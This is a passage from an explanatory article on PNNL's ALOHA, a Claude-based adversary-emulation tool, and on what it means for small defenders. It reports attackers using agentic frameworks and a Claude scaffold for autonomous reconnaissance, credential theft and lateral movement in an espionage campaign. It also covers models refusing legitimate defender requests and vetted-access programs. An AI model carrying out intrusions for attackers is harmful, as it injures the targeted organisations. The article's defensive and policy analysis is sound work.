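Justin Turner, a director at the consulting firm Protiviti, broadly agrees. Turner wrote to IT Brew that smaller teams have never been able to afford a full emulation programme, and that a platform like ALOHA could let them assess their defences more often and more realistically. Turner thinks it would be especially valuable for sites with operational technology, because it could fit an attack to their own networks and control systems. These comments concern the tool's potential, and IT Brew does not report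 that Turner had tried it.

### The price of a million tokens

The argument for small teams is mainly financial. IT Brew reports that professional penetration tests and red-team exercises cost tens of thousands of dollars. SIGNAL Media gives the same range for what companies charge to replicate attacks, and PNNL gives it for rebuilding a sophisticated attack by hand. These are different services, and none of the three sources gives an example or price list. The figures may also share an origin, since both reporters interviewed Truong and Willis.

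The range is still plausible. Willis estimated that one person needed 20 to 30 days to rebuild the attacks in the Conti playbook. At an assumed $150 an hour, those 160 to 240 hours would cost $24,000 to $36,000.

Claude's fees are small by comparison. PNNL doesn't name the model that generated a million tokens in one of its tests, but Claude Sonnet 4 is the most likely candidate. Anthropic's *Claude 4* lists that model's launch rates as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Pricing* still lists the same rates. If Sonnet 4 generated all of the million tokens, they cost $15.

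That sum leaves out Claude's input. A language model does not retain earlier requests, so an agent's scaffold normally resends much of the history with each new one, along with tool descriptions and the latest results. Anthropic charges for all of this text, but gives a 90% discount on text its servers have recently processed and cached. PNNL has not published the amount of input, so the table assumes 500 requests averaging 100,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total.

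| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Claude writes | 1 million | $15 | $15 |
| Text Claude reads, at the full price | 50 million | $3 | $150 |
| The same text, if it all comes from the cache | 50 million | $0.30 | $15 |

On these assumptions, the run would cost $165 without the cache and $30 with it, plus a few dollars to store the text initially. Other systems have had similar or lower fees. The South Korean system's fees were $0.35 per report, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network cost $168.

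Staff time would cost far more than the model fee. If the wholesaler's IT manager costs the firm $60 an hour and spends five days building a test copy of the network, two days studying the results and five days making repairs and running the attack again, those 96 hours would cost $5,760. Even the higher model fee would be less than 3% of the total. The firm may also have to pay for test machines and software licences. It could reuse the copy of the network, making the next emulation cheaper.

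This is still much less than $30,000, but outside testers provide a different service. They might look for weaknesses that aren't in any threat report, such as the wholesaler's outdated remote-access server. They also explain what they found, which may be worth a lot to a firm without a security specialist. A firm that could never have spent $30,000 doesn't save that amount by using ALOHA, but it gets a test it would otherwise have gone without, mainly by using 12 days of its IT manager's time.

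Cheaper rebuilding could also help firms that never run ALOHA, because companies might be more willing to share the attacks they rebuild. PNNL points out that a company has little incentive to share a rebuilt attack after paying so much for it, and Willis told IT Brew that, because of the expense, nobody in the industry shares TTPs. If 50 water utilities split the cost of a $30,000 rebuild, each would pay $600, so sharing would make emulation affordable even without a language model. But expense is probably not the only obstacle. An attack tailored to one company's network also reveals a lot about that network, and the company may want to keep those details private.

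### The work that stays with the team

The team first needs a usable threat report. The attacks that the South Korean system rebuilt matched long, detailed reports about twice as well as short ones, and a small organisation often has only a short public alert. Sometimes it can act on the alert without emulating anything. For example, Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* passes on an urgent federal warning that hackers affiliated with Iran are exploiting industrial controllers connected to the internet. A waterworks can check whether anyone can reach its controllers from outside.

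A small IT team would also need a complete list of the firm's machines to build the test network. Willis says that ALOHA adapts attacks to particular hardware and software, and it can explore a test network, but it will only find the machines included in it. In a firm with 200 computers and one IT person, nobody may have a complete list. If the wholesaler leaves an old server out of the copy, the emulation cannot show that the gang could have used it. The list is useful even without ALOHA, because the firm cannot update or monitor machines it has forgotten.

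Someone then has to judge the results, which is harder in a one-person IT department. ADMIN's *Emulate Attacks with MITRE Caldera* (2026) notes that many administrators already have to act as both attacker and defender because their organisations cannot afford separate teams. An administrator who starts an attack knows when it will happen and what to look for. The run can show whether the monitoring software raises an alert, but it gives little indication of whether the same person would notice that alert on an ordinary Saturday. The wholesaler could ask its outside IT provider to start a run on the test copy without warning, and send the copy's alerts to the inbox that receives real ones.

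Repairs may take the longest. Suppose 40 steps of a 100-step emulation raise no alert, and the IT manager needs two hours to write and test a rule for each. The rules would take 80 hours, or two working weeks, after an attack that took ALOHA an afternoon. Running more attacks would only add more rules to write. The manager would do better to find one change that stops many steps at once, such as removing the administrator's password from the shared folder.

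### Why one organisation noticed and another did not

Two CISA red-team exercises give some idea of what a team needs besides a good test. CISA ran them at the same time with nearly identical methods, one against a government organisation and the other against a water and wastewater utility, and published the results in August 2026. The red team got into both organisations by sending deceptive emails to employees (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*).

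The government organisation never reacted, but the utility's defenders isolated the three affected computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the exercise, the utility's staff had to give the red team access to another machine. From there the team took control of the network, but when it reached a gateway machine between the offices and the plant's controls, the defenders noticed again and cut that machine off.

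The organisation's software detected some of the activity but rated those alerts low or medium severity, and they were hard to spot among thousands of false alarms, some of them rated higher. According to Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, staff looked at some of the genuine alerts, but could not work out who owned the affected system or what it was for, and dismissed them. The organisation's several security teams used different software and could not see one another's alerts. Its analysts had no written procedure for passing on a doubtful case, so they tended to wait.

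WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's success to defenders who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, considers these factors more important for small teams than the number of security tools they own. The conclusion is plausible, but it comes from only two organisations, which probably differed in other ways too. The utility also had staff whose job was to watch for intrusions, which many small waterworks lack.

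ALOHA could have helped the government organisation with part of its problem. An emulation would have shown which alerts a real attack produces and how low the software ranks them, and staff could have used those examples to adjust the rankings. CISA recommends adjusting alerts in this way so that unusual events stand out from normal business. The test copy would need realistic background activity, because a medium-severity alert that is easy to spot on a quiet copy might be one of thousands on the live network. The wholesaler should compare the alerts from an emulation with those from a normal week.

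The analysts lacked permission to act, which no emulation tool could have given them. The wholesaler can settle that in an afternoon by writing down who may disconnect a computer without asking and who to call at the weekend.

Quick detection did not make up for the utility's other weaknesses. It stored some passwords as readable text, and some of its accounts required only a password, with no second proof of identity. The red team eventually gained access to every employee's email. At the government organisation, the team had started from a web application that still had its default password. A small team can look for these problems directly. It should probably do so before spending 12 days on an emulation, which may otherwise only confirm that an attacker with an administrator's password has an administrator's access.

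### What a small team can use now

As of early December 2026, PNNL does not appear to have released ALOHA itself, either as open source or as a product. Truong told SIGNAL Media that the team would "love to be able to open source it", but Willis was more cautious because PNNL's commercialisation office must first approve a release. The researchers must also show that the software is safe and secure, which Truong said takes a long time, "and sometimes you don't get permission at all". The reviewers will presumably also consider how attackers could use it.

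SIGNAL Media mentions a federal policy that requires agencies to release at least 20% of their new custom code each year as open source. An agency can meet that target with other programs, so the policy doesn't require ALOHA's release. The team was discussing commercialisation with Anthropic and others in government and industry, and was integrating the technology into other products. A small firm may therefore first encounter ALOHA as part of a security product or as a service from its IT provider, rather than as a program it installs itself.

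Any version that relies on Claude will need maintenance. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company withdrew Sonnet 4 from its own service on 15 June 2026, about a year after the water treatment plant test. Other cloud providers set their own dates. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the model fees should fall if the number of tokens stays the same. But a different model may choose different commands, so somebody has to check that the emulation still works as intended. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice, which is not long for a team with one IT person. A fixed set of commands saved in Caldera can still be run after the model that wrote it is withdrawn.

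Caldera is free, and a small team can use it today. ADMIN presents it as a way to repeat an attack and adjust the defences without a red team on site. An administrator can learn to run a ready-made profile, but rebuilding a particular attack from a new threat report is much harder. This difference could reconcile ADMIN's account with Willis's statement that a single IT person cannot do adversary emulation without tools like Claude and ALOHA.

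For many small firms, one or two actions will be enough to start with. The wholesaler could use Caldera to search the shared folders on its test copy for passwords, then check whether its monitoring software detects the search. It doesn't need to reproduce the gang's whole attack to find the administrator's password. A utility could also test its industrial equipment with a version of Caldera that CISA and MITRE have announced for that purpose, but only on a model or an offline replica.

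Public bodies offer other help. CISA has provided free vulnerability scans to water utilities for some years, and organisations can also ask it for a red-team exercise. The Environmental Protection Agency offered free cybersecurity training throughout October 2026. The Virginia Department of Health has online tools that help waterworks assess their security and respond to incidents.

A small utility should not count on getting a CISA red team soon, however. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has sharply cut the agency's funding and staff and has proposed further cuts. CISA said in 2025 that it had not laid off its red team, but Starks notes that the statement followed reports that contractors, including some red-team members, had left. Caldera requires more skill than a CISA-run scan or exercise, but a team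 can start using it without waiting for anyone.

### Checking whether a patch works

PNNL plans to test software updates with ALOHA, building on DARPA's contest at DEF CON. This would address a different weakness, such as the wholesaler's outdated remote-access server. SIGNAL Media describes the wider aim as applying ALOHA to cyber reasoning systems, which find, analyse and repair software flaws automatically.

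To check an update, the wholesaler would need a copy of the server as it was before the update, and ALOHA's demonstration attack on the flaw would have to succeed on that copy first. If the attack fails both before and after the update, it may be badly written, and the firm has learned nothing about the update. If it succeeds before and fails afterwards, the update has stopped that attack, though others might still get around it. Somebody would still have to confirm that employees can log in remotely, since an update that disabled the server would also stop the attack.

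Most small teams should install an important update without waiting for this kind of proof, because installing it usually takes less time than testing it. Testing would be more useful when installing an update is disruptive or no update exists. A waterworks, for example, might have to stop a pump to update its controller. Axios reports that ALOHA would also test how severe a flaw is on a particular system, which could help the operators decide whether to stop the pump now or wait for the next planned outage. If the vendor has not yet issued an update, the operators could test whether a temporary measure, such as blocking outside connections to the controller, stops the attack.

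Willis's idea that ALOHA might also write the repair would help software makers more than small IT teams. The wholesaler probably doesn't have the source code for its remote-access server. Even if it did, an unofficial repair could stop the server from working or complicate the vendor's next update, and the IT manager would have to maintain the repair.

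## Misuse by attackers and limits on access

A criminal with a copy of ALOHA could use it to attack someone else's network, a risk the PNNL team is aware of. IT Brew reports that because ALOHA can help hackers as well as defenders, the researchers must consider how to prevent malicious use. They have not published a plan for doing so.

As of early December 2026, no public report describes anyone using ALOHA in a real attack. This is weak evidence about how useful it would be to criminals, since PNNL has not released the tool. Attackers already have other software that does similar work.

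### What attackers already use

CISA's notice *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) covers software in which language-model agents automate stages of an intrusion. CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. The notice names five frameworks as examples, but not ALOHA. It gives no incident count or success rate.

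According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more routes into each. The attackers still use the same tactics, techniques and procedures, and look for the same weaknesses. For ALOHA users, a threat report about a gang that worked by hand is therefore still a reasonable guide to a gang that uses agents.

The difference in speed matters, however. When CISA's red team attacked a water utility, the defenders took 20 minutes to isolate the last of the three affected computers. An attacker working at ALOHA's average pace in the water treatment plant test could complete about 11 steps in that time.

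Most of CISA's advice would have been sound before these frameworks existed: expose fewer machines to the internet, install updates promptly, use phishing-resistant login methods, limit what each account can reach and put barriers between parts of the network. CISA also urges organisations to decide in advance who may carry out approved containment steps, permission that the analysts in its other red-team exercise lacked.

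CISA also tells defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, so an emulation that runs too fast could be misleading. If a human gang spread an attack over a weekend and ALOHA repeats it at machine speed, the burst may set off an alarm that the gang would have avoided. The wholesaler would need a slow run to test its defenses against the original gang and a fast run to test them against a gang using agents.

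Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, describes attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks for highly automated intrusions. Google classes these as penetration-testing frameworks, a kind of software that defenders also use. In September, Google had reported that the more advanced attackers were starting to move from simple prompts to agents. SecurityBrief Asia recounts one case from that research, in which intruders took over a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a campaign to collect login credentials in less than six hours.

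The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives two examples from industry reporting in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In one, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly got into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, helped by weak passwords and the lack of a second login check. Defenders can find such weaknesses without emulating an attack.

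The other example, from June, looks much more like ALOHA. Attackers had several AI agents find new techniques in published security research, match them to known cybersecurity frameworks, try them in test environments against different security products and report the results. A defender would take the same steps in much the same order, but these attackers wanted to learn what the products would miss.

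### The code around the model

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could help and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

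Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Malware development appeared in 67% of the 832 accounts, and lateral movement in only 54, or 6.5%. But those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

The account with the maximum score belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Axios describes the attackers as Chinese and state-sponsored, and says they used Claude to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users did. Guru and colleagues say they stood out because they had built a scaffold around Claude that let it carry out reconnaissance, steal credentials and move between machines largely by itself. People chose the targets and directed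 the final removal of data.

This finding is awkward for PNNL, because its contribution to ALOHA was also a scaffold for Claude. If the scaffold is what makes an ordinary misuser dangerous, publishing a good scaffold is riskier than publishing another list of techniques. The comparison is limited, though, because Anthropic selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and its claim that the scaffold is important rests mainly on one exceptional group that could build its own.

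Guru and colleagues also point out that ATT&CK has no entries for an agent linking the stages of an attack or deciding by itself where to go next. This is consistent with CISA's statement that the techniques are unchanged. All 13,873 actions in Anthropic's data fitted existing ATT&CK categories, but those categories don't show whether a person or an agent connected the actions.

### How much AI helps a beginner

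In a randomised trial for AISI, the research organisation RAND measured how much AI helps beginners carry out cyberattacks. RAND asked 157 people to complete three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI.

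Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical backgrounds. Even if half the participants were novices, the margin of error on the 18 points could be as large as 22 points either way. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

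A few months later, RAND's researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour and that the model fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

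The second study used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and a scaffold that let Claude run commands itself instead of advising a person who then had to run them. RAND did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the scaffold. No novices took part in the second study. Given the simple prompts, it is reasonable to conclude that they could do the same, but a novice might choose the wrong target or fail to notice that the agent had stopped. The targets also had no active defenders.

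Results from a hacking competition were different. Hack The Box, a security training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that the teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among the elite, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The uneven split suggests that teams chose whether to use AI, which makes the comparison less reliable than a randomised trial. The results still fit RAND's finding in one respect, since an agent may let a beginner finish a prepared exercise without making them as effective as an expert with the same agent.

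### The case for and against releasing ALOHA

Truong and Willis would like to make ALOHA open source, subject to PNNL's formal approval. The argument for wide release is that attackers already have equivalent tools, so secrecy mainly hurts defenders, and that the defenders with the least money have the most to gain. The argument against it is that a dependable tool could help people who cannot attack a network now, while many defenders would lack the staff and test site to use it well.

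CISA's and Google's findings leave little doubt that some attackers have comparable software. But ALOHA is particularly good at turning a written account of an attack into a working one, which could help one gang copy another. The Conti playbook, which Willis used as an example of ALOHA's speed, was a training manual for criminals. GAO's June case suggests that some attackers, though not necessarily all, can already turn published research into attacks. A free tool from a national laboratory, with clear instructions and support, would presumably reach more people.

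ALOHA would also be less convenient for attackers than for defenders. An attacker would have to get the Caldera client past antivirus software, while a defender can make an exception for it. This would probably stop beginners more often than experts.

Poorer defenders have the greatest need but would not necessarily gain the most, because they lack staff time more than software. GAO lists cost and a shortage of AI skills among defenders' obstacles, and the competition results suggest that less skilled teams may get the least from an agent. Free software would help these organisations more if it came with money or people. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for public funding for small businesses and local utilities, among others.

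Defenders need staff and a test site to use ALOHA, which makes releasing it less beneficial but no more dangerous. Attackers can do without most of these things. An attacker benefits from any run that reaches the customer records, while the wholesaler needs a run that matches the gang's route, someone who can interpret it and time to fix the problems it finds. If ALOHA departs too far from that route, the wholesaler therefore loses more than an attacker does.

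RAND's second study weakens the fear that ALOHA would help beginners carry out attacks. If anyone who can install Claude Code can already solve these challenges, ALOHA would add less to a beginner's abilities than it would have in 2025. It would also add less to a defender's, since defenders can use the same general-purpose agents. ALOHA's remaining advantages would be features that matter mainly to defenders, such as keeping to a threat report, logging each step and repeating a run under the same conditions.

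PNNL could first publish the software that compares a run with the threat report, marks Claude's substitutions and separates blocked steps from badly written ones, because it would be of little use to a criminal. PNNL could share the ready-made attack tools, such as the one for getting past a Windows security feature, only with organisations it has checked. It hasn't said whether its code can be split this way.

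Another reason to start with a limited release is that PNNL could widen access later if it saw no misuse, but could not recall code that thousands of people had copied. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that advances in AI will favour attackers in the near term, partly by making sophisticated attacks easier. Guru and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. Both could be right, in which case delaying wider access would be more valuable now than in a few years.

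### When the model refuses

ALOHA also depends on Claude complying with prompts that lead to attacks. Truong told IT Brew that language models might someday refuse such prompts, even for approved work. Researchers would then have to agree with the models' makers on how to do the work safely, or write better specifications.

Many defenders already faced high refusal rates by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Model makers cannot easily avoid refusing defenders, because a request to copy passwords from a test server can look exactly like a request to copy them from a victim's.

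Like failed steps, even rare refusals add up over a long attack chain, and the most harmful steps are the most likely to trigger them. An emulation of the wholesaler's gang might search for passwords but not delete backups, which could be the step the firm most needs to test.

A refusal by Claude could also give the firm false confidence. If Claude declines to write the command for encrypting the dummy files and the run ends there, a hurried reader might conclude that the firm's defences had stopped the attack. ALOHA would need to record refusals separately from failed or blocked commands, and PNNL has not said whether it does.

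OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced attack work, including getting past login checks and gaining higher privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with the reduced safeguards that OpenAI gives to most approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for a smaller group, completed 95.0%.

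OpenAI chose difficult requests, so the figures don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse 98% of the requests in an ordinary emulation. But the plant test included gaining higher privileges, which OpenAI also tested. Defenders who want to re-enact such an attack may need the higher level of approval, because basic approval may make almost no difference.

### Who can get fewer refusals

Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some safeguards for security professionals they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels and covers Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends to replace the one used in the plant test. OpenAI has two levels, under the name Daybreak. The table gives the rules as of about the start of December 2026.

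| Level | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, adversary emulation | Organisations only |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking updates | Organisations and individuals |
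| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing demonstration attacks | Organisations only |

The wholesaler could probably get Defense Access. It would have to prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it uses a second login check and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login check must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. With this access, the IT manager could use Claude to write a detection rule for the weekend login.

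Running the gang's attack, by contrast, falls under Red Team Access, where Anthropic lists adversary emulation. That level is for testing firms and in-house teams whose main work is offensive security. An in-house team has to provide evidence of the organisation's security programme, such as a recognised security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It also has to name its leader, give its size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certifications, public evidence of its work or a redacted report of an earlier test.

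The organisation must also carry out background checks, control the devices its testers use and restrict their outgoing network connections. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. A furniture wholesaler with one IT manager would be unlikely to qualify. Willis's hope that a single IT person could do adversary emulation therefore depends on Anthropic's rules as well as on ALOHA. An organisation that doesn't qualify can keep using the ordinary models, though Claude may refuse some steps.

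The wholesaler could instead hire a testing firm. A small firm without formal accreditation can apply if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. The firm needs separate approval to work for customers, and it may give them only finished results that its staff have reviewed. The wholesaler would get a useful report, but it would have to go back to the firm to repeat the attack each time, losing some of the advantage of cheap replays.

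A security company that wanted to sell ALOHA as a product would face a larger obstacle. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that the greatest risk comes from people who can direct a model themselves, and that a product which returns only a patch or an alert is much safer. ALOHA's main attraction is that users can describe any attack in English. Anthropic would class it as an unconstrained product, and is not yet accepting applications to offer such products with reduced safeguards. A customer with its own Red Team Access might be able to use ALOHA through a vendor's platform, but would first have to meet the same requirements. PNNL may have a separate arrangement as Anthropic's partner, though neither has announced one.

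At all three levels, even for approved users, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage and extortion. An emulated ransomware attack imitates at least two of these, and an attack on CELR's model plant might imitate physical damage. Anthropic doesn't specify how the rules apply to dummy files or a test pump. It also normally requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, which is another reason to replace real passwords before copying a network for a test.

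Some applicants may be rejected for reasons unrelated to skill. In October, Anthropic listed factors including an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

OpenAI's rules would leave the wholesaler in a similar position. Its IT manager could apply alone for Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI says requires a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. Daybreak Red requires stronger verification and an application from an organisation, and approved users may not offer it to their own customers. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardened network in all 12 of its runs, refuses fewer requests only for users with Red access.

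Some organisations can apply for help with the cost. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. A small waterworks could request credits through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, which is open to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and people who maintain open-source software. A furniture wholesaler fits none of those groups, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee credits to those who apply.

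These checks will stop some attackers from getting the least restricted models, but they will not stop all misuse, as OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges. An attacker who runs a freely available model on private hardware needs no approval, while a law-abiding defender may wait weeks to get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. PNNL could therefore make ALOHA's code free and still have little control over who can use it with the best models.

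### What Anthropic gains from the partnership

The partnership with PNNL gives Anthropic evidence for deciding where to set limits on access. A PNNL release reprinted in insideHPC's *PNNL Enlists GenAI for Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says Anthropic gets rigorous testing of its technology to prevent misuse. Watching Claude replace a failed tool on a realistic plant network shows more about how it could be used in an attack than asking it questions about hacking would.

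Anthropic presents the project as one of several in which the government supplies knowledge that an AI company lacks. It previously worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on ways to measure and reduce nuclear risks from AI. Anthropic expects future models to be more resourceful than Claude was in the plant test, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

Anthropic has not named a safeguard that it changed because of ALOHA, but after its study of banned accounts it updated the software that detects high-risk users and began developing ways to recognise agents that carry out many attack steps by themselves. ALOHA's logs could help with that work, since they record what a long, authorised attack by Claude looks like. They might also help Anthropic avoid blocking defenders who run such attacks.
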